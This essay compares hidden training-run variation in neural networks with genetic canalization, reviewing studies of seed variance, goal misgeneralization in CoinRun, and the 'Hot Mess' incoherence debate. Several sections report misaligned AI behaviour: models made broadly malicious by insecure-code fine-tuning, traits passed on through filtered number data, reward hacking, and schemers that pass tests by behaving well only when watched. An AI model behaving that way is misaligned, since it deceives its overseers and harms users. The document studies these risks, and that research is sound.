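Two networks can be equally accurate and still disagree, because they may be right about different images. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers for 16% of held-out images and 51% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%. The runs also shared many errors on the unfamiliar ObjectNet images. The two ResNet-50 runs agreed on 49% of them, but each was right about only 26%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%. With more than a hundred kinds of object in the test, chance would produce very few such matches. For BiT, the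 share of identical mistakes was also at least 23%.

Medical systems gave similar but weaker evidence. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, varying only the seed of the last training stage. The networks differed more in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test images (one-sided p = 0.007). In a parallel experiment on skin conditions, they checked four skin types, and in one of them the runs differed in a way that sampling noise could not easily explain (p = 0.03). With four checks, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time.

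### One language model, fine-tuned a hundred times

The image classifiers differed by a few points at most, but on a language task the spread can cover most of the scale. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. BERT is a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text. All runs started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small final layer and the order of the training examples.

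On held-out sentence pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then used a test set that includes pairs where a shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The grower paid the packer" does not imply "The packer paid the grower". Guessing would give 50% on these pairs.

| Type of sentence pair | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
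|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Misread prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Misread relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Misread conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive read as active | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The top row is the closest match in machine learning to Waddington's experiment. Runs that looked the same on familiar data gave very different results on a new kind of input. In the bottom row, all 100 runs failed almost every time on pairs such as "The grower was paid by the packer" and "The grower paid the packer". The same networks, under the same change of conditions, had one failure that depended on the seed and another that did not. A company that deployed one of these models would see consistent behavior in both cases, because a classifier of this kind always gives the same answer to the same input.

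Shared failures also occurred on familiar data. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 held-out pairs right and the same 526 wrong. A typical run made about 1,570 mistakes, so about a third of its mistakes were on pairs that every run got wrong. McCoy and colleagues point out that some of these 526 pairs arguably have the wrong label in the dataset.

They suggest that the loss has many separate minima that are equally attractive to the training procedure, so small accidents decide where a run ends. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues sorted the 100 networks into those that used the shortcut and those that relied on sentence structure, and found that the two groups lie in separate basins, low regions separated by higher loss. In the two-weight model, by contrast,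 all the equally good solutions lie on one connected line. Hidden differences between networks can therefore be differences of kind as well as degree, as when some flies have a crossvein and others do not.

D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT itself five times from scratch, then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times. Both stages affected the results on the shortcut tests, and models fine-tuned from the same BERT model tended to resemble one another. The researchers also measured how strongly a model's judgments about sentences such as "a doctor is walking" correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. On a pronoun task, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the 100 models. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across models of different types, so changing the seed affected this behavior about as much as changing the type of model.

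Models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other, which matters because many products are built on a few pre-trained models. A company can get some variety by fine-tuning one parent with different random seeds, but all its products will inherit whatever the parent's own seed determined.

### How much depends on the seed

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) measures the effect of the random seed more precisely than 50 or 100 runs would allow. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times for each of four training lengths and tested every run on the same 10,000 images. After the longest training, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and some pairs of runs differed by more than a point. But the runs that did best on one half of the images did no better than average on the other half. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation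 would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images, and the rest of the variation comes from chance in which images are in the test set.

This does not mean that the networks are alike. One of the test images, for example, got a correct answer from 36% of the 60,000 networks and another from 61%, so the between-run variance for each of these images is close to its maximum of 0.25. Both answers were correct in 21.8% of networks, almost exactly the 22.0% that independence predicts. Each run makes its own scattered mistakes, and these average out over many images. A general formula connects the two levels:

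variance of a run's true error rate = average covariance between its errors on two random inputs

The covariance is positive if runs that get one input wrong are more likely than other runs to get another input wrong. For familiar images, it is almost zero.

Jordan then trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers and found that distribution shift changes this. The standard deviation of the true accuracy was 0.034 points for ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 points for the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. By the formula, mistakes on drawings must cluster within runs, as they would if some networks relied more than others on a feature that drawings lack. Jordan reports that the cause is unknown. A spread of a quarter of a point would also hardly matter to someone choosing a classifier. The size of the spread presumably depends on whether the new inputs all test the same neglected feature, as McCoy and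 colleagues' swapped sentences did, or a mixture of many.

No one has trained a large language model from scratch thousands of times, and experiments that compare random seeds use small models or few runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs were generally very consistent, with some outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much models from different seeds differ in the probabilities they give to the next word or word fragment. These differences first fell sharply, then rose sharply, and finally shrank slowly. In this last phase, larger models converged faster and the smaller ones never converged. The differences were smaller for frequent words than for rare ones, as one would expect if training corrects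 rare situations only weakly.

*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports convergence. The researchers trained classifiers to recognize which of several language models had written a text, where the models differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of their training data. The language models were easier to tell apart early in their training than after a trillion tokens (word fragments). The experiment did not test whether the remaining differences would show up in unfamiliar tasks.

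Changing both the starting weights and the data order produces little more variation between training runs than changing either one alone. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Two independent effects of those sizes would have combined to give 0.0105. Each figure comes from only five runs, but the pattern fits what Jordan and others have found in image classifiers, where almost any small disturbance at the start of training produces nearly the full spread.

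*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for the largest of these models, which has 3 billion parameters, trained from three random seeds with and without an extra preliminary stage on artificial data. The extra stage improved results on several standard tests with every seed. Its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the scores of the models trained without it differed by 1.6 points between seeds, so a comparison based on one run could not have shown whether the stage helped on that test.

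Fine-tuning on small datasets can be much less stable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances in accuracy of 12 to 18 across five seeds on three language tasks. If accuracy is in percent, these are standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.3 points. Ordinary tests reveal such differences between runs, so they are not hidden in the way that hidden genetic variation is.

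There is also evidence that one undesirable behavior, emergent misalignment, depends little on chance differences between training runs. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes an attempt to reach other solutions for one such task by changing the learning schedule. None of the successful runs combined better general behavior with an equal or lower training loss. This is only one task, and varying the schedule may miss solutions that other changes would reach, but the result suggests that training with another seed would not fix the problem.

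None of these experiments uses a model of current size to repeat what McCoy and colleagues did, with many runs and a test on which a known shortcut fails. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) illustrates why. It studies how long the starting weights keep their influence during training, and it uses small image classifiers because the researchers wanted to vary the seed and many other settings extensively.

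Models from different developers also resemble one another more than their separate origins might suggest. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, cite several studies, by Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues among others, as evidence that the errors of models become highly aligned as the models grow larger. This limits what a user can gain by consulting several models. If each of m models has variance s² on some input and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

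s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

If ρ is 0, ten models reduce the variance to a tenth. If ρ is 0.5, more than half remains, and adding more models can't bring it below half. A majority vote can even make the result worse. Most of McCoy and colleagues' runs failed on swapped subjects and objects, so a vote among them would tend to favor the wrong answer over the one that a few runs had learned correctly. A developer who uses one AI system to check another has the same problem, because the checker tends to miss mistakes it would have made.

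### Erratic behavior in one fixed model

Hägele and colleagues (2026) studied the within-model variance of chatbots and similar systems to find out what kinds of failure to expect from capable AI systems. A system might consistently pursue the wrong aim, as in goal misgeneralization, where a model competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions. Or it might behave inconsistently, as a "hot mess", a phrase from an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author of the 2026 paper. Sohl-Dickstein points out that humans are intelligent yet often inconsistent, and suggests that AI systems may be the same.

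Hägele and colleagues give a fixed model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into squared bias and variance. They define error-incoherence as

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

which is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes average out completely. They stress that this differs from the classical use of the terms, in which researchers retrain the model. The bias they measure therefore includes whatever the model's random seed has fixed.

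For multiple-choice questions, the error is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer. Suppose a question has two options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 in half of its attempts and 0.1 in the other half. The average error is 1.20. The bias is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which puts both options at 0.5, so the bias is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The remaining 0.51 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.51/1.20, or 0.42. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 every time has the same average error, but its error-incoherence is 0.

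The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), real programming problems (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps toward the minimum of a simple function.

The most consistent finding of Hägele and colleagues is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. This held when they compared questions that called for short and long reasoning. It also held within a single question, where attempts with more reasoning than usual were less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. But longer reasoning may not be the cause, because a model confused by a question may both reason longer and answer less consistently.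 When they instructed the models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

The effect of model size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as consistent as the smaller models' errors or less consistent, and the trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as networks grew, so variance made up more of the remaining error. In a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's essay, people rated more intelligent animals, humans, organizations and AI models as less coherent, although the survey measured only opinions.

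Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of E, using 320 answers per question. As theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance start out equal, averaging 32 attempts cuts error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.03 and nearly halves the error. A system that acts in the world often cannot average its attempts, because it cannot undo an action and try again. Averaging one model's attempts also does not reduce the effect of its seed. That requires averaging separately trained models, as *Pre-training under infinite compute* did.

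These results are weak evidence about hidden variation. The tasks differ in difficulty and length, but the study never compares familiar conditions with unfamiliar ones. A hard chemistry question may be more similar to the models' training data than an easy question about russet apples. Because the study uses fixed models, it also cannot show how much of their bias would have changed in another training run.

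### The dispute over incoherence

Critics objected to the measure. The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, although it hardly makes any errors. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. The post also criticizes the paper for leaving out deceptive schemers (systems that hide their real aims) and argues that mistakes due to lack of ability differ from mistakes due to inclination.

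A short calculation supports the objection to the ratio. For SWE-bench, Hägele and colleagues use squared error on unit tests, which a program either passes or fails. If a model fails a given test with probability p, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence on that test is 1 − p, which is the pass rate. If the model improves from failing 90% of the time to failing 10% of the time, its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, although we would not call it more erratic. Over a set of tests, the ratio depends on how the failures are spread. A model that always fails three tests in ten and always passes the rest has an error-incoherence of 0, while one that fails every test 30% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.7.

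Members of the team replied in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. In one reply, they conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more exact, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR website refers to a model's "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In another reply, they argued that developers work hard to reduce the overall error but make no comparable effort to change its composition, so it is worth knowing what the remaining failures will look like. They also argued that a schemer fits the framework, because a system that consistently brings about an unwanted outcome has a large bias.

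That last answer is correct by definition. But a schemer that behaves well whenever someone tests it makes no errors on the tests, so neither bias nor variance would reveal it. The critics' point about ability also matters for the science questions, where a model that always picks the same wrong answer probably lacks some knowledge and need not have an unwanted aim. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that the method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals.

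Consistency is also a poor guide to whether a model has understood a task. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examines programming requests that are too vague to have a single meaning. (Here "underspecification" describes the request, not the training.) Across models and benchmarks, vague requests led to more varied programs on average. Yet for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the vague requests in one benchmark, a model's ten attempts all produced programs that behaved identically. The model had settled on one reading, often not the intended one. Repeating the request would not reveal other readings to the user, who could mistake the agreement for correctness.

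## Training conditions chosen by designers

Networks may disagree or share a mistake wherever the training data don't determine the right behavior. Developers can look for these gaps and fill them, but they miss some, and the data they add can have unintended effects. Hidden differences between networks can therefore remain even when developers collect data carefully.

### Breeding as a closer comparison

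In January 2026 a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares proposed selective breeding as a better model of training than evolution in the wild, because breeders control their animals' living conditions. Developers likewise choose the text a language model learns from and later design its practice tasks and rewards. The critic's main example is dogs, which have evolved a strong hormonal response to human faces over about ten thousand years alongside people. Dogs also have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Many recent breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression.

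The critic uses dogs to answer the argument about condoms. Breeders selected dogs only for good behavior in the places where they lived, not for general fitness, so nobody would call dogs a failure for not maximizing their fitness everywhere. A model trained with rewards similarly learns behaviors that suit its training tasks. On this view, the useful question is how well those behaviors match what the trainers wanted, and dogs are a fairly reassuring case.

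The critic also notes two differences between breeding and training. Breeders have to wait for a useful mutation, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight as it processes the examples. A language model can describe in detail what people want from a companion, which nothing in a dog's genome represents. The critic expects both differences to make training more effective than breeding, but adds that a model may understand what its developers want without acting on it. Developers may also reward the wrong behavior, as when a chatbot trained to please its users confirms their delusions. Good behavior in a dog may be weak evidence about a much more capable system, and the critic imagines, for example, superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with better owners.

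Like a breeder, Waddington chose both the conditions his flies met and which flies reproduced. By shocking every generation, he made selection act on a response it had probably seldom acted on before. But breeders can select only on behavior they see. A shepherd whose dogs have never been near a road has not selected against chasing cars, and the dogs may differ widely in how they react to their first car.

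### Rare conditions

Developers often know that a situation occurs but have few examples of it. The two-weight model shows what they gain by adding more. Suppose again that a share p of the training examples has x₂ = −x₁ and the rest have x₂ = x₁. The common examples determine the sum of the weights, and the rare ones determine the difference d = w₁ − w₂, whose correct value is 1. The loss is

L = ½[(1 − p)(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + p(d − 1)²]

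and without weight decay each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in d by

1 − 2ηp

The error in d therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to p. With a learning rate η of 0.01, gradient descent removes 99% of the error in the sum in about 230 steps if p is small, but needs about 230/p steps to remove 99% of the error in d. If the situation makes up one example in a thousand, that is about 230,000 steps. The error in d still approaches zero for any p above zero if training continues.

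With weight decay, d again stops short of 1, leaving an error of λ/(2p + λ). If p is far below λ/2, the network stays wrong about the rare situation however long it trains.

Natural selection has a similar limit, because drift overwhelms small advantages. Suppose that each organism in the earlier population of N has a probability p of meeting a rare condition during its life, and that among those that meet it, the better version of some gene increases the number of offspring by a fraction s. The average advantage is ps. By a standard formula of population genetics, a mutation to the better version is about

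e^(2Nps)

times as likely to spread through the whole population as a mutation back to the worse one. When ps equals 1/N, this factor is 7.4. When ps is a tenth of that, the factor is 1.2, and chance almost entirely decides which version the population ends up with.

The table compares the two processes with η = λ = 0.01, a population of 10,000, and s = 1%. The last column gives the long-run share of time that the population has the better version, assuming mutations are rare and equally common in both directions. A value of 50% means that selection has no influence.

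| Share p of the rare situation | Steps to remove 99% of the error, no decay | Error that remains with decay | Time with the better gene version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2,300 | 5% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 23,000 | 33% | 88% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 230,000 | 83% | 55% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3 million | 98% | 50.5% |

Gradient descent without decay learns rare cases slowly, while selection may never learn them. With decay, gradient descent also has a threshold, at p near λ/2, compared with p near 1/(Ns) for selection. Below these thresholds, networks trained with decay all fail in nearly the same way, whereas isolated populations may fail in different ways. Networks trained without decay differ from run to run if training stops early, because each keeps part of its random starting error.

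A designer can move a rare case up the table by repeating it during training. Showing the one-in-a-thousand examples a hundred times as often lowers the remaining error from 83% to 5%. Reducing λ a hundredfold instead would have the same effect on the error, but training would take about a hundred times as long. A wild population cannot change how often it meets a condition, although a larger population can adapt to rarer ones. Repetition cannot help if p is zero, because the designer has no example to repeat.

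### What a varied past does in simulated evolution

A lineage that has met many conditions might cope better with new ones. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested this by evolving logic circuits and RNA molecules on a computer. Each circuit had up to 12 gates, wired according to its 104-bit genome, and had to compute a yes-or-no function of four inputs x, y, w and z. One goal was to answer yes if x differs from y or w differs from z. In some simulations, a population of 5,000 circuits evolved toward this goal for 100,000 generations. In others, the goal switched every 20 generations to a related one, such as to answer yes if x equals y or w differs from z. The goals thus combined the same kinds of parts in different ways. The RNA simulations followed the same plan with 500 molecules evolving toward a folded shape with three hairpin-like loops. In the changing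 version, individual hairpins in the target shape opened or closed when the goal switched.

Within a few thousand generations, populations evolving under changing goals could switch to an earlier goal with one or two mutations, often in a single generation. Populations that had evolved toward a fixed goal took about a dozen times as long to reach a related one. In the circuits that evolved under changing goals, a mutation at one of a few positions in the genome replaced a whole part of the circuit's function without disturbing the rest.

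Parter and colleagues then set goals that neither kind of population had faced, and had equal numbers of the two kinds compete. The table gives the share of contests won by descendants of the population that had evolved under changing goals.

| New goal | Circuits | RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar parts in a new combination | about 75% | about 68% |
| One part never met before | about 70% | no significant advantage in speed of adaptation |
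| Random function | about 50% | not part of this contest |

Past exposure to varied goals helped the populations only when the new goal had the same structure as the old ones. Switching between two randomly chosen goals usually prevented the populations from finding a good solution that could adapt to both.

The populations with a changing past also had less genetic variation than those with a fixed goal, and the more goals they had met, the less variation they had. The reason is easiest to see in the RNA. Under a fixed goal, a stretch that only has to form an open loop can have almost any sequence, so individuals come to differ there. If the same stretch must sometimes close into a hairpin, selection constrains its sequence even while it is open. Parter and colleagues conclude that fast adaptation came from each individual's potential, not from differences among individuals. Iwasaki and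 colleagues found the same effect in gene networks. This suggests that training neural networks on more varied data should make runs more alike in unfamiliar conditions.

The benefit for a network in use is less certain, because the simulated populations adapted through further mutation and selection. The closest counterpart is a network that learns quickly when its owner retrains it at the second plant, not one that already works there. Once the goal stopped changing, even slight selection for small circuits made the populations lose their readiness for new goals within a few tens of generations. Similarly, fine-tuning a broadly trained model on one narrow task might undo some of what the broad training achieved.

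Kouvaris and colleagues ran a test that is closer to how a trained network is used. Their simulated organisms had four body parts, each with two possible useful forms. Eight combinations of these forms were the class of targets, but selection favored only three of them during evolution, switching from one to the next after a set number of generations. Development followed the gene-network formula, so an organism's starting gene activities acted like a network's input and its table of gene interactions like the weights. After evolution, the researchers kept the interactions fixed, started development from random gene activities, and recorded which body plans appeared.

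The result depended on how often the target changed. When it changed every two generations, evolution settled on a compromise that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, the organisms could produce only the first target. When it changed every 40,000 generations, they produced all three and, rarely, three body plans that selection had never favored. No switching speed produced every body plan in the class. At first, the organisms became better suited to both past and possible future targets. Later they kept improving on past targets but got worse at the others. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, in which a model fits accidental features of its training examples.

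Kouvaris and colleagues therefore borrowed three remedies from machine learning.

| Remedy in evolution | Counterpart in machine learning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the target of each generation | Training on noisy data | Delayed overfitting but did not prevent it |
| A fitness cost for the squares of the gene interactions | Weight decay | Prevented further overfitting, but never produced the whole class |
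| A fitness cost for their absolute sizes | A penalty that drives many weights to exactly zero | Produced all eight body plans |

The last remedy, a penalty on the absolute sizes of connections, worked because the four body parts varied independently. The right network therefore had few connections between them, and this penalty removes unnecessary connections. Too strong a penalty, however, prevented the organisms from learning anything. In the two-weight model, the same penalty would not make the runs agree, as weight decay does, because weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same total size as two weights of 0.5. Designers who know the structure of their problem can choose a remedy that fits it, whereas in evolution the penalties and noise depend on circumstances.

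These simulations cannot show how much the members of a population would differ in new conditions, because Kouvaris and colleagues represented the population by one average genotype and kept only mutations that improved it. They also tested only new combinations of familiar parts. A russet apple under a yellow lamp is such a combination only if the company has photographed russet apples under white lamps and other apples under yellow ones.

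### The kind of variety that matters

The designers of the video game CoinRun tried to prevent overfitting by automatically generating many varied levels. In each level, a character starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play the game with the coin always at the right end of the level, then moved the coin to random places. The networks still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had apparently learned to go right, which had always earned the reward. This happened with several random seeds, so the failure was systematic.

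Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization so as to separate it from mere incompetence. Let τ be the path that a trained network takes in the new environment. They compare two probabilities of that path: p_agt(τ), its average probability among agents that pursue various goals, and p_dev(τ), its average probability among mechanical rules that pursue none. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low and, on average,

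p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small grid world, where the calculation was feasible, a player that walked reliably to the goal's old position had a calculated probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a player that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems.

In CoinRun, networks pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and higher percentages helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the trained player could then find coins anywhere in a level.

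The two-weight model suggests why a little variety can be enough. Suppose x₂ = kx₁, where k varies among the training examples with an average of 1 and a variance of v. The loss is then

L = ½[(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + vw₂²]

and it reaches zero only if w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1. Without decay, any variation in k therefore leads to the correct weights in the end, and these are correct even for values of k far outside the training range. With decay, w₂ settles near λ/(v + 2λ). If λ is 0.01, w₂ is 0.5 when k never varies, 0.33 when k has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.04 when the standard deviation is 0.5.

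Other kinds of variety do not correct w₂. If the lamps at the first plant become brighter and dimmer, x₁ and x₂ change together, so k stays at 1 however many photographs are added. CoinRun's changing obstacles were variety of this kind, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level.

A network with many layers does not necessarily extrapolate as well as this small model. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained networks to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they then moved the cheese, the networks still went to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a small region around the corner during training, the corner was no longer a reliable guide, but the networks kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

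Sometimes a designer would have trouble even stating what the training levels lack. In another maze, the reward was always a yellow line during training. When Langosco and colleagues offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the network chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data never separated color from shape, so neither choice is wrong by those data. In another game, the player earned rewards by opening chests, which required keys, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the proportions were reversed, the player went out of its way to collect keys it did not need. A designer would have to think of each of these cases in advance, and training levels for one would not help with the others.

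A test score alone can also hide such a failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a player trained with the coin always on the right collected it in 59.13% of levels, but many of those coins simply lay on its way. A baseline player collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the paper attributes the small difference to the trained player's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some easier goal must coincide with the intended one in training but not elsewhere. They note that real problems commonly meet both conditions, and cite human evolution as an example. Broad training data can therefore make a system more competent without giving it the intended goal, and that competence could make a wrong goal more harmful.

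All of these players were small networks in simple games, and their designers already knew which feature to vary. Evidence from larger systems is harder to interpret. The BiT network that D'Amour and colleagues tested did far better than ResNet-50 on ObjectNet. It was trained on more images, but it was also larger, so the extra images may not explain the gain.

### Unintended effects of chosen data

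Filling a gap can also change a model's behavior elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved. This was the first known case of emergent misalignment, and according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the researchers discovered it by accident.

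*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a version of Qwen2.5. It also notes that neither fine-tuning on secure code nor fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational produced the effect. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the intentions that the examples implied on the part of the code's author also seem to have mattered.

At least two kinds of model fit the examples of insecure code equally well. One writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before, and the other is malicious in general. Fine-tuning is therefore underspecified, as the apple sorter's training was. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues as showing that becoming malicious in general is the easier solution for the model. This fits the earlier experiment in which changes to the learning schedule failed to produce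 a better-behaved model. Breeders face a similar problem when one gene affects several traits, because selecting for one trait changes the others.

Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice and with examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports that harmless data can also have surprising effects. Training on outdated bird names, for instance, shifted the identity that a model took on. Checking each example for harmful content would not have revealed this risk.

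It is hard to say how often emergent misalignment occurs, because the rate depends heavily on how researchers measure it. They typically ask a second language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) follows earlier work and counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Under this rule, a model whose typical alignment score falls from 90 to 35 could still have a rate of zero, and a further fall to 25 could raise the rate to nearly 100%.

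Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found that the choice of questions and of the scoring model also affects the rates, and that such tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, comparing each model before and after fine-tuning. Models with similar overall rates often differed greatly in which behaviors had changed. A developer can therefore learn little from a single rate about what to expect from a particular model.

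The effect may also depend on incidental features of the data. In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but this turned out to be largely due to the lengths of the responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, further training could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is much more brittle than earlier studies implied. A developer can therefore change the result without noticing which feature of the data was responsible, though this does not mean that the result varies between seeds.

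*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also reports an objection by Minder and colleagues, who think training on narrow data is a poor stand-in for a model's full training and recommend mixing in harmless data. Developers who add a few security examples to a broad training set may therefore never see the strong form of the effect.

But filtering the data does not always protect a model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666, 911 or 187 (the section of the California penal code on murder). Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned, even though a developer reading them would have seen only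 ordinary numbers.

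## Training a network to be robust, compared with evolved robustness

A designer who cannot foresee every condition a network will meet can still train it to be robust by searching during training for altered inputs on which it does badly. Natural selection can also favor robustness, but selection for robustness to mutations is usually weak, because an organism benefits from a buffer against mutations only if it carries a harmful mutation, and each gene rarely mutates.

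### How strongly selection favors genetic robustness

Proulx and Phillips (2005), in *The Opportunity for Canalization and the Evolution of Genetic Networks*, calculated the largest advantage that such a buffer could have. Let the fittest type have a fitness of 1 and let w̄ be the average fitness of the population. The difference, L = 1 − w̄, is called the load. A new allele that perfectly hid every harmful effect would give its carriers a fitness of 1, so they would multiply 1/w̄ times as fast as the average. But the allele can itself mutate into a useless form, at a rate μ_c per generation. Its advantage s is therefore limited to

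s ≤ (1 − μ_c)/w̄ − 1 ≈ L − μ_c

For a single gene in an organism with one copy of it, the load equals the gene's mutation rate μ, however harmful the mutations are, because selection removes the worse ones faster. A spare copy of the gene would hide these mutations but would mutate just as often, so its advantage would be μ − μ, or zero. With two copies of each gene, the load can reach 2μ, which leaves an advantage of at most μ. If a buffer protects n genes that affect fitness independently, the limit is about

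nμ − μ_c

With a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵ per gene, a buffer for 10 genes can have an advantage of about 0.01%, and one for 100 genes about 0.1%. In a population of a thousand, drift would overwhelm the smaller advantage. Proulx and Phillips calculate that a heat shock protein such as Hsp90 could spread in a population of about 2,000 if it protected 100 genes perfectly. An imperfect buffer would need a larger population.

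The limit also depends on how the genes interact. If several genes can each perform the whole function, the load falls to the lowest mutation rate among them, and another buffer has almost nothing left to repair. In a pathway that fails when any one gene fails, the load can in theory reach 2.7 times nμ, but Proulx and Phillips found this extra load only in a narrow range of conditions in their numerical calculations.

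Mutation rates do not limit the load from the environment. If one organism in ten meets a condition that cuts its number of offspring by 10%, the load is 1%, as much as 1,000 independent genes would produce by mutation. When a whole population meets a condition in the same generation, the load is larger, because long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of fitness. A drought that halves everyone's offspring in one generation out of ten lowers the ordinary average by 5% but the geometric mean by 6.7%. Selection can then favor a genotype that copes with drought even if it does slightly worse on average. Migrants carrying alleles suited to other places can also create a large load, since migration can be much more frequent than mutation.

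### Robustness as a by-product

If selection for genetic robustness is usually weak, something else must explain why organisms tolerate so many mutations. Genetic robustness may be a side effect of selection for robustness to the environment, because heat and mutation can disturb the same molecules. Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, cite simulations by Ancel and Fontana in which selection favored RNA molecules that held their shape despite small disturbances from outside. The molecules also became more resistant to mutation, until evolution nearly stopped.

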